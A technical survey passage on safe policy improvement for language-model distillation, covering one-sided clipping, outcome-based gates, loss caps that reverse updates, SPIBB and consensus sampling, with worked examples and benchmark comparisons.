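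Errors in the size of an advantage don't make the policy worse if the sign is right. A lemma in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) states that if an update raises the probabilities only of actions with positive advantages, and lowers only those of actions with negative advantages, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state.

One-sided clipping doesn't always meet the lemma's condition. In the bandit, the middling action has a positive advantage, but its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.581 because the teacher almost never recommends it. The return still can't fall, because the lemma's proof only needs the expected advantage in each state to be non-negative. For the same reason, it would be safe to ignore the sizes of the advantages and give every action with a positive advantage the weight $T(a)$.

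The sizes of the advantages become useful when some of the signs are wrong. Huang and colleagues argue that a good value network gets the sign wrong mostly when the advantage is close to zero, where a weight based on size limits the damage. The bounds above support this. If weights ignore size, the possible loss per step is about $\eta\varepsilon$ instead of $\eta\varepsilon^2/4$, making it 80 times as large at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

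### Why clipping noise creates a bias

Estimates from sampled responses have random errors, and clipping turns those errors into a bias. Suppose an action's true advantage is zero and its estimate is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Clipping keeps the positive errors and sets the negative ones to zero, so the average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.4\,\sigma.$$

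Repeating the update doesn't cancel this error, because each repetition adds a positive amount on average. If all the estimates are pure noise, the average weight is $0.4\sigma T(a)$, and the update approximates a forward-KL step towards the teacher with step size $0.4\sigma\eta$. With enough noise, the student therefore gets approximately the same update that made it worse in the two-route task.

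The bias can reverse the ranking of two actions. For example, a safe action might always earn 0.5, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. If both student and teacher choose each action half the time, the student's return is 0.4, and the true advantages are +0.1 for the safe action and −0.1 for the gamble. When each advantage is estimated from one attempt, the safe action's clipped estimate is always 0.1. The gamble's is 0.6 when it wins and 0 when it loses, which averages 0.18. The gamble therefore gets the larger weight, and the student's return falls.

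Self-imitation learning can make the same error when rewards depend on luck. Signed estimates avoid it because each loss counts as −0.4, so the gamble's average is the correct −0.1.

Averaging several attempts before clipping reduces the bias. With ten attempts, the gamble's average clipped estimate falls to 0.02 and the return rises again. Subtracting a threshold before clipping also reduces the bias. A threshold of $\sigma$ lowers the average of clipped pure noise from $0.4\sigma$ to $0.083\sigma$, and a threshold of $2\sigma$ lowers it to $0.0085\sigma$. The average never reaches zero, so with random errors of this kind a threshold makes harm unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

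### When states share a network

The proof also assumes that an update can set the probabilities in each state separately, which isn't possible in a neural network with shared weights. So Sabbaghi and colleagues present their theorem as a result about policies, not about the gradient steps that train a network. In a real network, some states may have a negative expected advantage, and then it matters how often the new policy visits them.

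Conservative policy iteration, the algorithm by Kakade and Langford, handles this by requiring an improvement only on average. It starts from a candidate policy $\pi'$, which could be a network trained with one-sided clipping. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the candidate's expected advantage, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. If $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, the algorithm adopts the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

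A small $\alpha$ keeps the new policy close to the states on which $\mathbb{A}$ was measured. Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and the largest reward $R_{\max}$, and prove that

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R_{\max}}\quad\text{guarantees a gain of at least}\quad\frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R_{\max}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\mathbb{A}=0.01$, the new policy takes its action from the candidate once in 40,000 steps, and the guaranteed gain is 0.0000125.

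The mixture avoids interference because the old network stays unchanged. At each token, the mixture randomly picks which network to use. But 20 updates require 21 networks, and Schulman and colleagues call such mixtures unwieldy. The guarantee also needs a reliable estimate of $\mathbb{A}$. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) points out that large errors in the value estimates can prevent any improvement. However, an algorithm of this kind only needs estimates in the states it visits, and it can make those more accurate by sampling more continuations.

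Schulman and colleagues extended the bound from mixtures to any new policy. Its penalty for changes in the states visited becomes infinite at $\gamma=1$. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives undiscounted versions for responses of limited length, in which the penalty grows with response length.

The classical form of this bound is too loose to be useful for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The bound then limits the error in the predicted change in return only to 1,677, although the maximum reward is 1. Because the bound grows with the square of the response length, reducing it to 0.01 would require a divergence of about $6\times10^{-10}$ per token.

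The paper derives tighter bounds and excludes a whole response from training if it violates the limit. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits on early tokens because a change there affects everything that follows. It also limits the total change up to each point.

Huang and colleagues prove that a version of PPO-Clip, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, approaches the best possible policy with a two-layer neural network. But the network width their proof requires grows with the twelfth power of the number of updates, so going from one update to ten multiplies it by a trillion. Their bound also covers only the best policy found during training, so a later policy could still be worse.

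### Other methods called clipping

Many papers use "clipping" for methods that limit the size of a signal but leave its direction unchanged. The cap on teacher weights in AOPD is one of these. The best known is the ratio clip in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the family of algorithms that includes PPO-Clip. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. For each token, PPO maximises

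$$\min\bigl\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr\}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The update uses both positive and negative advantages. The rule limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy, but an advantage with the wrong sign still changes it in the wrong direction.

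The ratio clip also doesn't limit the loss when a token has a negative advantage but its probability has risen, so the loss keeps growing with $\rho$. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) therefore adds a second cap, called dual clipping, at three times the size of the advantage. *Towards Better Training Signal* (Huang, Liu and Chen, 2026) instead clips the product $\rho A$ between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. This method's best accuracy on maths benchmarks was 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points higher than PPO's.

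Other methods cap the distillation signal itself. *DTDD* (2026) tests limits of ±1 and ±5 and finds that they can suppress instability late in training. The tighter limit reduces a harmful signal of +3 to +1, so each update does less damage but still moves the policy in the wrong direction.

Capping parts of the loss is less predictable and can reverse the direction of an update. In *DualOPSD* (2026), which trains the teacher along with the student, average accuracy over three model sizes was 29.6% with the teacher's full KL loss, 27.0% with the lower part removed and 17.8% with the upper part removed.

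Some one-sided methods don't use the student's advantage. *OPOD* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one student with separate teachers for text, images and audio. It keeps the teacher's signal only for tokens that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, so the teacher can't lower the student's probability for a token when it is already higher than the teacher's. Without this rule, the average score over twelve benchmarks fell from 70.8 to 69.0, with one run of each version.

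The rule can still keep harmful training signals. In the two-route task, the teacher is more likely than the student to take the difficult route, so the rule keeps the harmful signal that moves the student towards it, though it removes the signal that moves the student away from the safe route. The student in *OPOD* also learns from rewards, which may correct some of these mistakes, but adding rewards doesn't restore the guarantee.

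*ASKD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does use the reward, but for whole responses. Distillation on the student's own text mostly lowers the probability of what the student wrote, so *ASKD* sets the part of the loss that does this to zero whenever the student's answer is correct. This protects correct answers that the teacher would be unlikely to write. The student still learns from the teacher when its answer is incorrect, but the rule does not check whether the student could finish the approach that the teacher prefers.

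## What clipping and gating do in language-model training

One-sided clipping is safe when the advantages are exact, but language-model training usually provides only one pass-or-fail score for a whole response. In 2026 many researchers built gates that use this score to control how much of the teacher's signal is kept. Their papers mostly compare gates with plain distillation, but a guarantee against getting worse requires a comparison with the student before training.

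That comparison reveals little if the student had almost no ability before training, because it had little to lose. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, ran a more demanding test. Their student, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already averaged 19.1% on five sets of hard maths problems, and their 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 26.2%. Plain forward-KL distillation lowered the student's average to 15.2%. They report two scores for each set, the average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries, and nine of the ten scores fell.

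### Weighting by advantage

AOPD weights the teacher's actions by the student's advantage and has a reward-improvement theorem. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-1.7B with larger Qwen3 models as teachers. On the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition with 30 problems, the student's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 35.0%. Plain distillation reached 32.1% with forward KL and 32.6% with reverse KL, so AOPD led by less than one problem. Its lead was clearer on held-out problems from the training collection, where it scored 78.4% and forward KL scored 73.2%.

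They also compared AOPD with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that needs no teacher. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO reached 22.3% on the AIME. A method that adds distillation to GRPO reached 25.0%, well below distillation alone.

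In these runs, none of AOPD's eight scores fell below the untrained student's, and none of forward-KL distillation's did either, so the theorem made no visible difference to safety. The methods also used different sampling settings, which may explain part of the gap in accuracy.

The gap between AOPD and plain distillation was much larger when the teacher was a copy of the student that had a worked solution. On the same AIME problems, plain distillation left the 1.7-billion-parameter student at 15.6%, while AOPD again reached 35.0%. An 8-billion-parameter student went from 27.5% to 41.7% with plain distillation and to 52.1% with AOPD.

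AOPD's only drop in score was on the biology test SciKnowEval, where the student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answered two fewer questions correctly. Plain distillation raised the same score from 36% to 44%. The test is so small that each score has a standard error of nearly seven points, so the drop is not evidence against the theorem. The theorem also covers only the expected reward on the training task.

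### Agreement with the verifier

*SG-OPD* (2026) uses a simpler gate, which checks whether the verifier and the teacher give each token the same sign. The verifier's sign is positive if the response did better than the others in its group, and the teacher's is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. (The paper's printed formula reverses the teacher's sign, but its text and worked figure use the definition given here.) The method amplifies the teacher's signal where the signs match and multiplies it by a setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1 where they differ.

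Setting $\beta=0$ would discard the teacher's signal whenever the signs disagree. This resembles one-sided clipping, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. In the two-route task, the student takes the difficult route 10% of the time and usually fails there, while the teacher favours it. On the choice of route, the gate keeps the teacher's signal only when the student succeeds on the difficult route or fails on the safe one. The student succeeds on 10% of its trips along the difficult route and fails on 10% of its trips along the safe one, so the gate removes 90% of the harmful signal. The signal that remains still favours the difficult route, and a small update still lowers the return. The verifier checks whether a trip succeeded, while an advantage would also account for how often the other route succeeds.

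In the experiments, the best setting was $\beta=1$, which discards nothing. They used a Qwen3-1.7B student, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning on maths, and four sets of competition problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 27.55% |
| Signal amplified on every token, best strength | 27.99% |
| Signal amplified on every token, strength 1.8 | 24.71% |
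| Amplified only where the signs agree, strength 1.8 | 28.78% |
| The same, plus verified teacher solutions early in training | 29.53% |

The gate seems to work here by making strong amplification tolerable, but the gain may not carry over to other set-ups. When *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* repeated the method with a different 1.7-billion-parameter student, the student averaged 41.7% over seven benchmarks, one percentage point below plain distillation.

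*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole responses. The gate keeps a response with a positive GRPO advantage only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. It keeps any other response only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does. Training then applies the full reverse-KL loss at every token of the kept responses.

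When every response to a prompt is correct, all the GRPO advantages are zero, and this gate treats zero as failure. It therefore trains the student on exactly the correct answers it is meant to protect, those to which the teacher assigns low probability. In the two-route task, the gate drops most responses, but the loss is an average over the kept tokens and includes the full pull towards the teacher at the first choice. The loss therefore also pulls the student towards the difficult route as strongly as it would without a gate.

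Akhondzadeh and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into one with 1.5 billion parameters, using maths and coding problems. With responses of up to 1,024 tokens, gated distillation raised the student's average over six benchmarks from 42.7% to 46.9%, while plain distillation raised it to 44.0%. With the gate, the student's score fell on one benchmark, IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 52.1% to 48.6%. Plain distillation lowered that score to 46.3%, so the gate prevented less than half of the loss.

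### Failed attempts or successful ones

DiffGate uses the teacher only on responses that fail, and most strongly on prompts the student rarely solves. If a share $p$ of the responses to a prompt are correct, and response $i$ has reward $R_i$ and GRPO advantage $G_i$, then each of its tokens $a$ gets the label

$$G_i+\lambda\,(1-p)^{\gamma}(1-R_i)\cdot 2\tanh\!\left(\frac12\log\frac{T(a)}{S(a)}\right).$$

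The label multiplies the gradient that makes the token more likely. The last factor has the same sign as the teacher's log-ratio but stays between −2 and 2. On a correct response, the teacher's part is zero. If every response fails, the GRPO advantage is zero and the student learns from the teacher alone. This happened for 14–36% of prompts early in training.

This rule passes the two-route test. The student succeeds 82% of the time, so with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$ the teacher adds only 0.14 to the label for taking the difficult route and failing, while GRPO contributes −2.1. The update therefore moves the student away from the difficult route. More generally, the teacher has the most influence on prompts where the student succeeds least often. This is sensible because the student has little performance to lose on those prompts, although updates on them can still worsen its performance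 on others through the shared weights.

Tiwari and colleagues prove that the teacher's contribution is bounded and shrinks as the solve rate rises, but say this doesn't imply that the full training procedure converges. They trained students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on maths and code, with these average accuracies:

| Student and task | Untrained | Reverse-KL distillation | GRPO | DiffGate |
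|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, maths | 5.9% | 12.0% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| 1.7B, maths | 19.1% | 19.3% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.6B, code | 19.6% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| 1.7B, code | 38.2% | 43.2% | 43.4% | 45.2% |

On maths, DiffGate was slightly less accurate than GRPO, though it solved more problems at least once in eight tries. One of its 32 scores on individual maths and code benchmarks fell below the untrained student's. The larger student solved 10.8% of the HMMT25 competition problems at least once in eight tries, down from 14.2% before training, a difference of about one problem in thirty. GRPO lowered the same student's average on science questions, which were not part of its training, from 27.5% to 14.3%, while DiffGate raised it to 39.2%.

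Tiwari and colleagues gate by outcome because the teacher's disagreement is a poor indicator of errors. On maths, the average disagreement over a response separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and on code only slightly better.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) recommends the opposite, using the teacher only on correct responses. The teacher is a copy of the student that sees a worked solution. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni cut off the student's responses partway and let each model finish them. When finishing failed responses, the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. For correct responses, the rates were 99% and 95%. They argue that the teacher's lead on failed responses comes from information the student won't have, so the student can't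 learn to reproduce it.

The OASIS method samples eight responses per problem and trains on the shortest correct one. It improved on the untrained student by 3.2 to 3.8 points at three model sizes. Plain distillation gained 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters but only 0.14 at 8 billion.

The two recommendations are compatible because the teachers differ. A larger model that continues a failed attempt uses only information the student also has, whereas a copy of the student that is given the solution may just be steering towards that answer. Besides changing the gate, OASIS selects short, correct responses. This removes all the responses that hit the length limit without giving an answer, which make up over 60% of responses in ordinary training.

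### Correlation with the reward

Instead of a yes-or-no gate, *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* uses a sliding weight. Let $z$ be +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, let $\ell_t$ be the teacher's log-ratio at token $t$, and let $\nu$ be the median size of the log-ratios in the response. The weight is

$$g_t=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta z\ell_t/\nu)}.$$

Tokens get a weight above one half where the teacher agrees with the outcome and below one half elsewhere. The method then rescales the weighted signals to keep their total size in each response the same. It uses $\beta=0.001$, so only large log-ratios move the weight far from one half. A log-ratio a thousand times the median gets a weight of 0.73 if it agrees with the outcome and 0.27 if it doesn't.

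The paper proves that, to first order, reweighting beats plain distillation if and only if the weights tend to be larger on tokens where following the teacher raises the return. This condition can't serve as a safety check, because finding those tokens requires the gradient of the true return. Reweighting can also beat plain distillation without improving on the student.

With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average over seven maths benchmarks to 46.2%, compared with 42.7% for plain distillation. For a 4-billion-parameter student, the averages were 50.8% and 48.4%. No score fell below the untrained students', but those students averaged only 3.3% and 5.3%.

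A control experiment suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on whether responses were right or wrong. When the researchers shuffled the right-or-wrong labels among responses, accuracy on three of the benchmarks was 1.5 points above plain distillation's, compared with 3.2 points for the full method. They ran the shuffled version only once, so this is a rough estimate of how much of the gain depends on the labels.

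Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, calculate an actual correlation. For each prompt they take four responses, add up the log-ratios between the teacher and the original student in each one, and correlate the totals with the rewards. If the correlation is $c$, the student $S$ trains towards a target proportional to

$$T(a)^{1+\lambda c}\,S_0(a)^{-\lambda c},$$

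where $S_0$ is the student before training. With $\lambda=0.25$, the strength $1+\lambda c$ ranges from 0.75 to 1.25, so even a teacher whose preferences always run against the reward keeps three-quarters of its pull. In the two-route task the correlation is −0.44, which correctly indicates a problem, but it lowers the strength only to 0.89.

The correlation is also undefined when all four responses get the same reward, which happened in about 65% of groups. In those groups, the method uses a fixed strength of 1.25. In the remaining groups, the correlation is computed from only four responses, so it would have a standard deviation of 0.58 even if the teacher's preferences had nothing to do with correctness.

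The benchmark results are nonetheless good. Over eight maths benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 31.0% to 53.3%, compared with 50.9% for plain distillation. A 4-billion-parameter student improved from 36.0% to 66.4%, compared with 64.7%. None of the 16 scores fell below the untrained student's. In a test on two AIME competitions, a negative $\lambda$, which strengthens the teacher where it disagrees with the verifier, gave the same average as plain distillation, so a mistaken adjustment of this size apparently does little harm. Shi and colleagues prove that averaging their signal over all possible next tokens doesn't change the expected update, but they give no guarantee about the return.

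### Comparison with the student's alternatives

Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, replace the log-ratio with the difference in probability, $d(a)=T(a)-S(a)$. Log-ratios have no upper limit, but these differences lie between −1 and 1. For each token the student produces, they subtract the average difference over the student's own choices:

$$D(a)=d(a)-\sum_v S(v)\,d(v).$$

$D$ measures how much the teacher favours a token over the student's other options. The method subtracts the response's average $D$ from each token's $D$, multiplies the difference by 10 and adds the result to the verifier's advantage. The teacher's contributions sum to zero over the response, so the average label equals the verifier's advantage, and the teacher only shifts credit between tokens.

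This cancellation does not guarantee safety. Chen and Pang point out that it applies to the labels and not to the gradients. Their bound also allows the teacher's part of a single token's label to reach 25, which can outweigh the verifier's part. In the two-route task, suppose the student takes the difficult route and fails. The teacher adds 8 to the label for choosing that route and the verifier subtracts 2.1, so training encourages the choice that caused the failure. A small update lowers the student's return, even though the method includes the true reward.

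Chen and Pang tested the method on real maths problems, using students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and two similar reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and REINFORCE++. Adding the teacher improved all 24 scores, each averaged over three runs. With REINFORCE++, the smaller student averaged 29.3% with the method, compared with 25.7% without a teacher, 27.5% with plain distillation and 13.5% before training. No score fell below the untrained student's.

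They also trained the teacher on the student's attempts, using the verifier's rewards. This raised the students' average accuracy by a further 1.0 to 1.5 points but lowered the teacher's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points.

### How capping a loss can reverse it

Distillation from a better-informed copy commonly uses a forward-KL loss, which has one term, $T(a)\log[T(a)/S(a)]$, for each possible next token. A common recipe replaces any term above a cap with the cap. Its designers wanted to keep stylistic words from dominating the training signal. In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues proved that the cap reverses the update on exactly the tokens where the student falls furthest short of the teacher. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, proves this too and also traces the effect through training.

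The update acts on logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. With the full loss, a gradient step changes a token's logit in proportion to $T(a)-S(a)$, so it raises any token that the student underuses. With the cap, let $K$ be the teacher's total probability on the tokens whose terms are below it. The change is then proportional to

$$T(a)-K\,S(a)\ \text{ for uncapped tokens},\qquad -K\,S(a)\ \text{ for capped tokens}.$$

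A capped term is constant, so it no longer pushes its token's probability up. The other terms still push that probability down, because they shrink when their own tokens gain probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1.

With two tokens and a cap of 0.5, the numbers are:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Loss term | Logit change, full loss | Logit change, capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
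| Preferred by teacher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.98, capped at 0.5 | +0.8 | −0.01 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.22 | −0.8 | +0.01 |

The capped update is 80 times smaller and is in the wrong direction. If training continues on this state alone, the student's probability for the preferred token falls towards zero. The student learns to match the teacher only if that probability starts above 52%, where the term is below the cap. With the cap of 0.05 that most of these methods use, it would have to start above 85%. Hossain and colleagues found that this cap removed 94–97% of the positive part of the loss.

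Huang and colleagues trained four pairs of Qwen3-4B students for 200 updates. Within each pair, the runs differed only in whether the loss had a cap of 0.05. The capped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many responses that ended in an endless loop as the uncapped runs. In the worst pair, 381 of the last 750 training responses ended this way, compared with 1 in the uncapped run.

The reversal explains this well. When a student begins to repeat itself, the teacher often puts more probability on a token that would end the repetition. Late in training, 71–84% of the teacher's probability for leaving a repetition was on capped tokens, and the capped students were only 41–70% as likely as their teachers to leave one. The uncapped students remained about as likely as their teachers to do so. The effect appeared in all four pairs, though each pair had only one run per setting.

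Removing the cap didn't make distillation safe. On the 2025 AIME, no run was significantly better than the untrained model. Two of the uncapped students scored below it although they rarely looped. A third scored zero because it stopped marking the end of its reasoning, so the grader found no answer.

### When clipping helps

The reversal happens because the cap is inside the loss that training differentiates. DiffGate computes the teacher's signal for the token the student produced, limits its size, and holds it fixed as a multiplier, so the direction stays the same. When Tiwari and colleagues used the raw log-ratio instead, average accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and the largest gradient in one coding run rose from 4.3 to 342.

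The benefit depends on how extreme the signals are. Chen and Pang tried the log-ratio in their own method, with the same two subtractions. Accuracy was 27.9% without a limit and 28.0% with a limit of ±5, a difference well within the variation between runs. The probability difference, which needs no limit, gave 29.3%.

Setting signals to zero is riskier than shrinking them. In the reward-aligned experiments, OPDVR discarded every token signal that conflicted with the outcome. The smaller student averaged 45.0% with OPDVR, compared with 42.7% with plain distillation and 46.2% with the sliding weight. A response with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps, so a hard gate discards useful signals along with bad ones.

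Adding more of the teacher's advice can also be a mistake. Chen and Pang also trained the student on the teacher's favourite token wherever the student had chosen and preferred a different one. They labelled the added token as they would a sampled one, except that they set the verifier's part of the label to zero when it was negative. Average accuracy fell by about two points at all three strengths they tested. They don't isolate the cause, but setting negative values to zero meant that a correct response could count in favour of the added token, while a wrong one never counted against it.

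### Theorems and measurements

Of the designs tested here, only AOPD has a theorem that the return can't fall, and that theorem assumes exact updates in each state and a limited step size. The theorems for DiffGate, *Residual Advantage* and the two correlation methods concern the size or average of the signal, or the comparison with plain distillation. The sign-agreement gates are supported by experiments, not theorems. The benchmark results look quite different from this ranking by theoretical support. Each row of the table below is for one student, and the last two columns count individual benchmark scores below the untrained student's.

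| Method | Untrained average | Plain distillation | Method | Scores that fell, plain | Scores that fell, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPD, maths, larger teacher | 29.3% | 45.8% | 48.6% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 42.7% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| DiffGate, 1.7B, maths | 19.1% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Reward-aligned reweighting, 1.7B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 46.2% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
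| Shi and colleagues, 1.7B | 31.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Chen and Pang, 1.7B, with REINFORCE++ | 13.5% | 27.5% | 29.3% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

In experiments where plain distillation raised the average by ten points or more, no individual score fell with or without a gate, so those experiments can't show whether the gate prevents losses. The rows for Akhondzadeh and colleagues and for DiffGate are more informative because plain distillation barely raised the average there and lowered half of the scores. Gating prevented most of those losses, though no theorem guaranteed that it would.

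Theory and experiment differ most on whether to discard conflicting advice. The proof for one-sided clipping requires removing every harmful signal, but *SG-OPD* got its best results when it removed nothing, with the sliding weight outperforming the hard gate. The proof assumes that the gate has each action's advantage, while these gates have only the final outcome of the response. *SG-OPD* also compared the two methods on students that could solve 3–5% of the problems before training. Losing useful advice hurts these students more than following some bad advice, but the balance could be different for a student that is more capable before training.

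## When the baseline itself is flawed

The guarantees so far take the baseline as given. But it may be a poor policy, the data may not show what it did or why, and it may change between training rounds. Some of these flaws break a theorem's assumptions, while others leave the theorem true but of little use.

### A bad baseline sets a low standard

The baseline in the earlier drug-dose example got 20% of dose questions wrong. A new policy with the same error rate counts as "no worse", and with $\zeta=0.05$, a policy that gets 25% wrong does too.

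An absolute standard only helps if there is something better than the baseline to fall back on, such as sending the question to a pharmacist. The high-confidence test of Thomas and colleagues allows an absolute standard, because the user chooses the minimum return. But if the minimum is 95% and no candidate passes, the test keeps the baseline, which is still wrong one time in five. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a risk tolerance, then uses data from a reference policy to calculate how freely a new policy can act without exceeding it. The guarantee holds for limited data, but the reference policy has to be safe.

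Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid relying on any single model. They take $k$ models and assume that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick a model at random and sample a response from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this response.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all $k$.
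4. If the response fails, try again, up to $R$ attempts in total, and then decline to answer.

A response that only one model would generate is rarely returned. For any set of unsafe responses, the chance of returning one is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. Suppose two of three models generate an unsafe response once in 1,000 responses, and the third does so half the time. With $s=2$ and $R=5$, the risk is at most 0.5%, compared with 17% for picking a model at random.

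The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. If each of $R$ attempts succeeds with probability $Z$, the chance of no answer is $(1-Z)^R$. With five attempts, that is 3% at $Z=0.5$ but 95% at $Z=0.01$. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the method can't help when all the models share a flaw.

### Copying a harmful habit

SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for any action that is rare in the data, including harmful actions. Suppose a coding agent reaches an unusual state in which it overwrites a file without a backup 5% of the time. The log has 40 visits to this state, so it contains about two cases of overwriting, and both destroyed someone's work. With a threshold of 20 occurrences, SPIBB keeps the probability at 5%. The log would need about 400 visits before SPIBB could lower it. The theorem still holds, because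 the new policy overwrites files no more often than the old one did.

The one-sided variant, which has no safety proof, would drop overwriting here because the two recorded disasters make it look worse than the alternatives. But the variant needs some evidence, and there is a 13% chance that 40 visits include no overwriting. Developers who already know that an action is harmful can forbid it without data by adding a filter like the one Galesloot and colleagues combine with SPIBB.

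Laroche and colleagues suggest that the variant may be a poor choice when the learner collects new data between updates, because it may be better to keep exploring rare actions. If the variant drops a good action after two unlucky failures, the next dataset won't contain that action. Once the new policy becomes the baseline, the action's baseline probability is zero, and neither SPIBB rule can raise it again.

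### Good advice that the gate blocks

One-sided clipping can lock a student into a mediocre habit. Suppose a student has an old method that works half the time and a new method that it completes only 10% of the time. The teacher always completes the new method and recommends it. The student tries it 1% of the time, so its return is

$$0.99\times0.5+0.01\times0.1=0.496,$$

and the new method has an advantage of $0.1-0.496\approx-0.4$. The gate therefore discards the advice to switch. For the moment this is right, because a student that switched today would succeed 10% of the time. But a student that first mastered the new method could double its return.

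The advice passes the gate once the student succeeds with the new method more than half the time. One-sided clipping can raise the success rate that far by itself, because the teacher's advice on how to finish has a positive advantage once the student has chosen the new method. Suppose finishing takes a single step that the student gets right with probability $q$. Each exact update then raises $1/(1-q)$ by the step size $\eta$, so with $\eta=0.1$ the student passes 50% after nine updates. With sampled responses, though, the student practices the new method in only one response in 100, and if it never tries the method, it never improves at it.

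Signed weights make the deadlock worse. In the method of Sabbaghi and colleagues, a step with $\eta=0.02$ cuts the student's use of the new method from 1% to 0.2%, or to 0.97% with their cap on the teacher's weights. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a related problem. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty,

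$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward.

Developers can use teacher data to break the deadlock. They can start practice responses from a point where the teacher has already chosen the new method, and have the student finish with the teacher's guidance, so that every response gives the student practice with the method. Even if training destroyed the student's ability to use the new method, the student's return would only fall from 0.496 to 0.495, provided that the updates don't affect other states through shared weights. Once the student succeeds 90% of the time with the new method, the advantage of switching is +0.4 and the gate lets the advice through.

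Letting the teacher finish the responses is useful for deciding what to practise. In this example the teacher always succeeds, so the new method is worth learning. But a gate that counted the teacher's success as the student's would open far too early, and the return would fall towards 0.10.

Developers can also train without a gate and adopt the finished student only if it passes a test, so a temporary decline does no harm.

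### Baselines known only from their records

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities. Developers can read these from their own student, but not from a doctor or a closed model that exposes only text. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the data. The estimated probability of an action in a given state is the share of recorded visits to that state in which the baseline took the action. If the data contain no visits to a state, the estimate assigns every action the same probability.

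Suppose an algorithm has a guarantee with tolerance $\zeta$ and failure probability $\delta$ when the baseline is known. With the estimate, the failure probability becomes $\delta+2\delta'$ and the tolerance becomes

$$\hat\zeta=\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded trajectories, and the user chooses $\delta'$.

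The proof has two parts. The first uses the original guarantee to compare the new policy with the estimated baseline, which could have produced the same data. The second uses the extra term to limit the gap between the estimated baseline and the true one, based on the difference in how often they visit each state and take each action. This second part is somewhat informal because the estimate depends on the same data that the proof compares it with. Simão and colleagues argue, but do not formally prove, that this dependence only helps.

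No setting of SPIBB can remove the extra term. If one could, the researchers point out, a user could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to match that policy. The term also depends on the number of trajectories, not steps, because steps within a trajectory are not independent.

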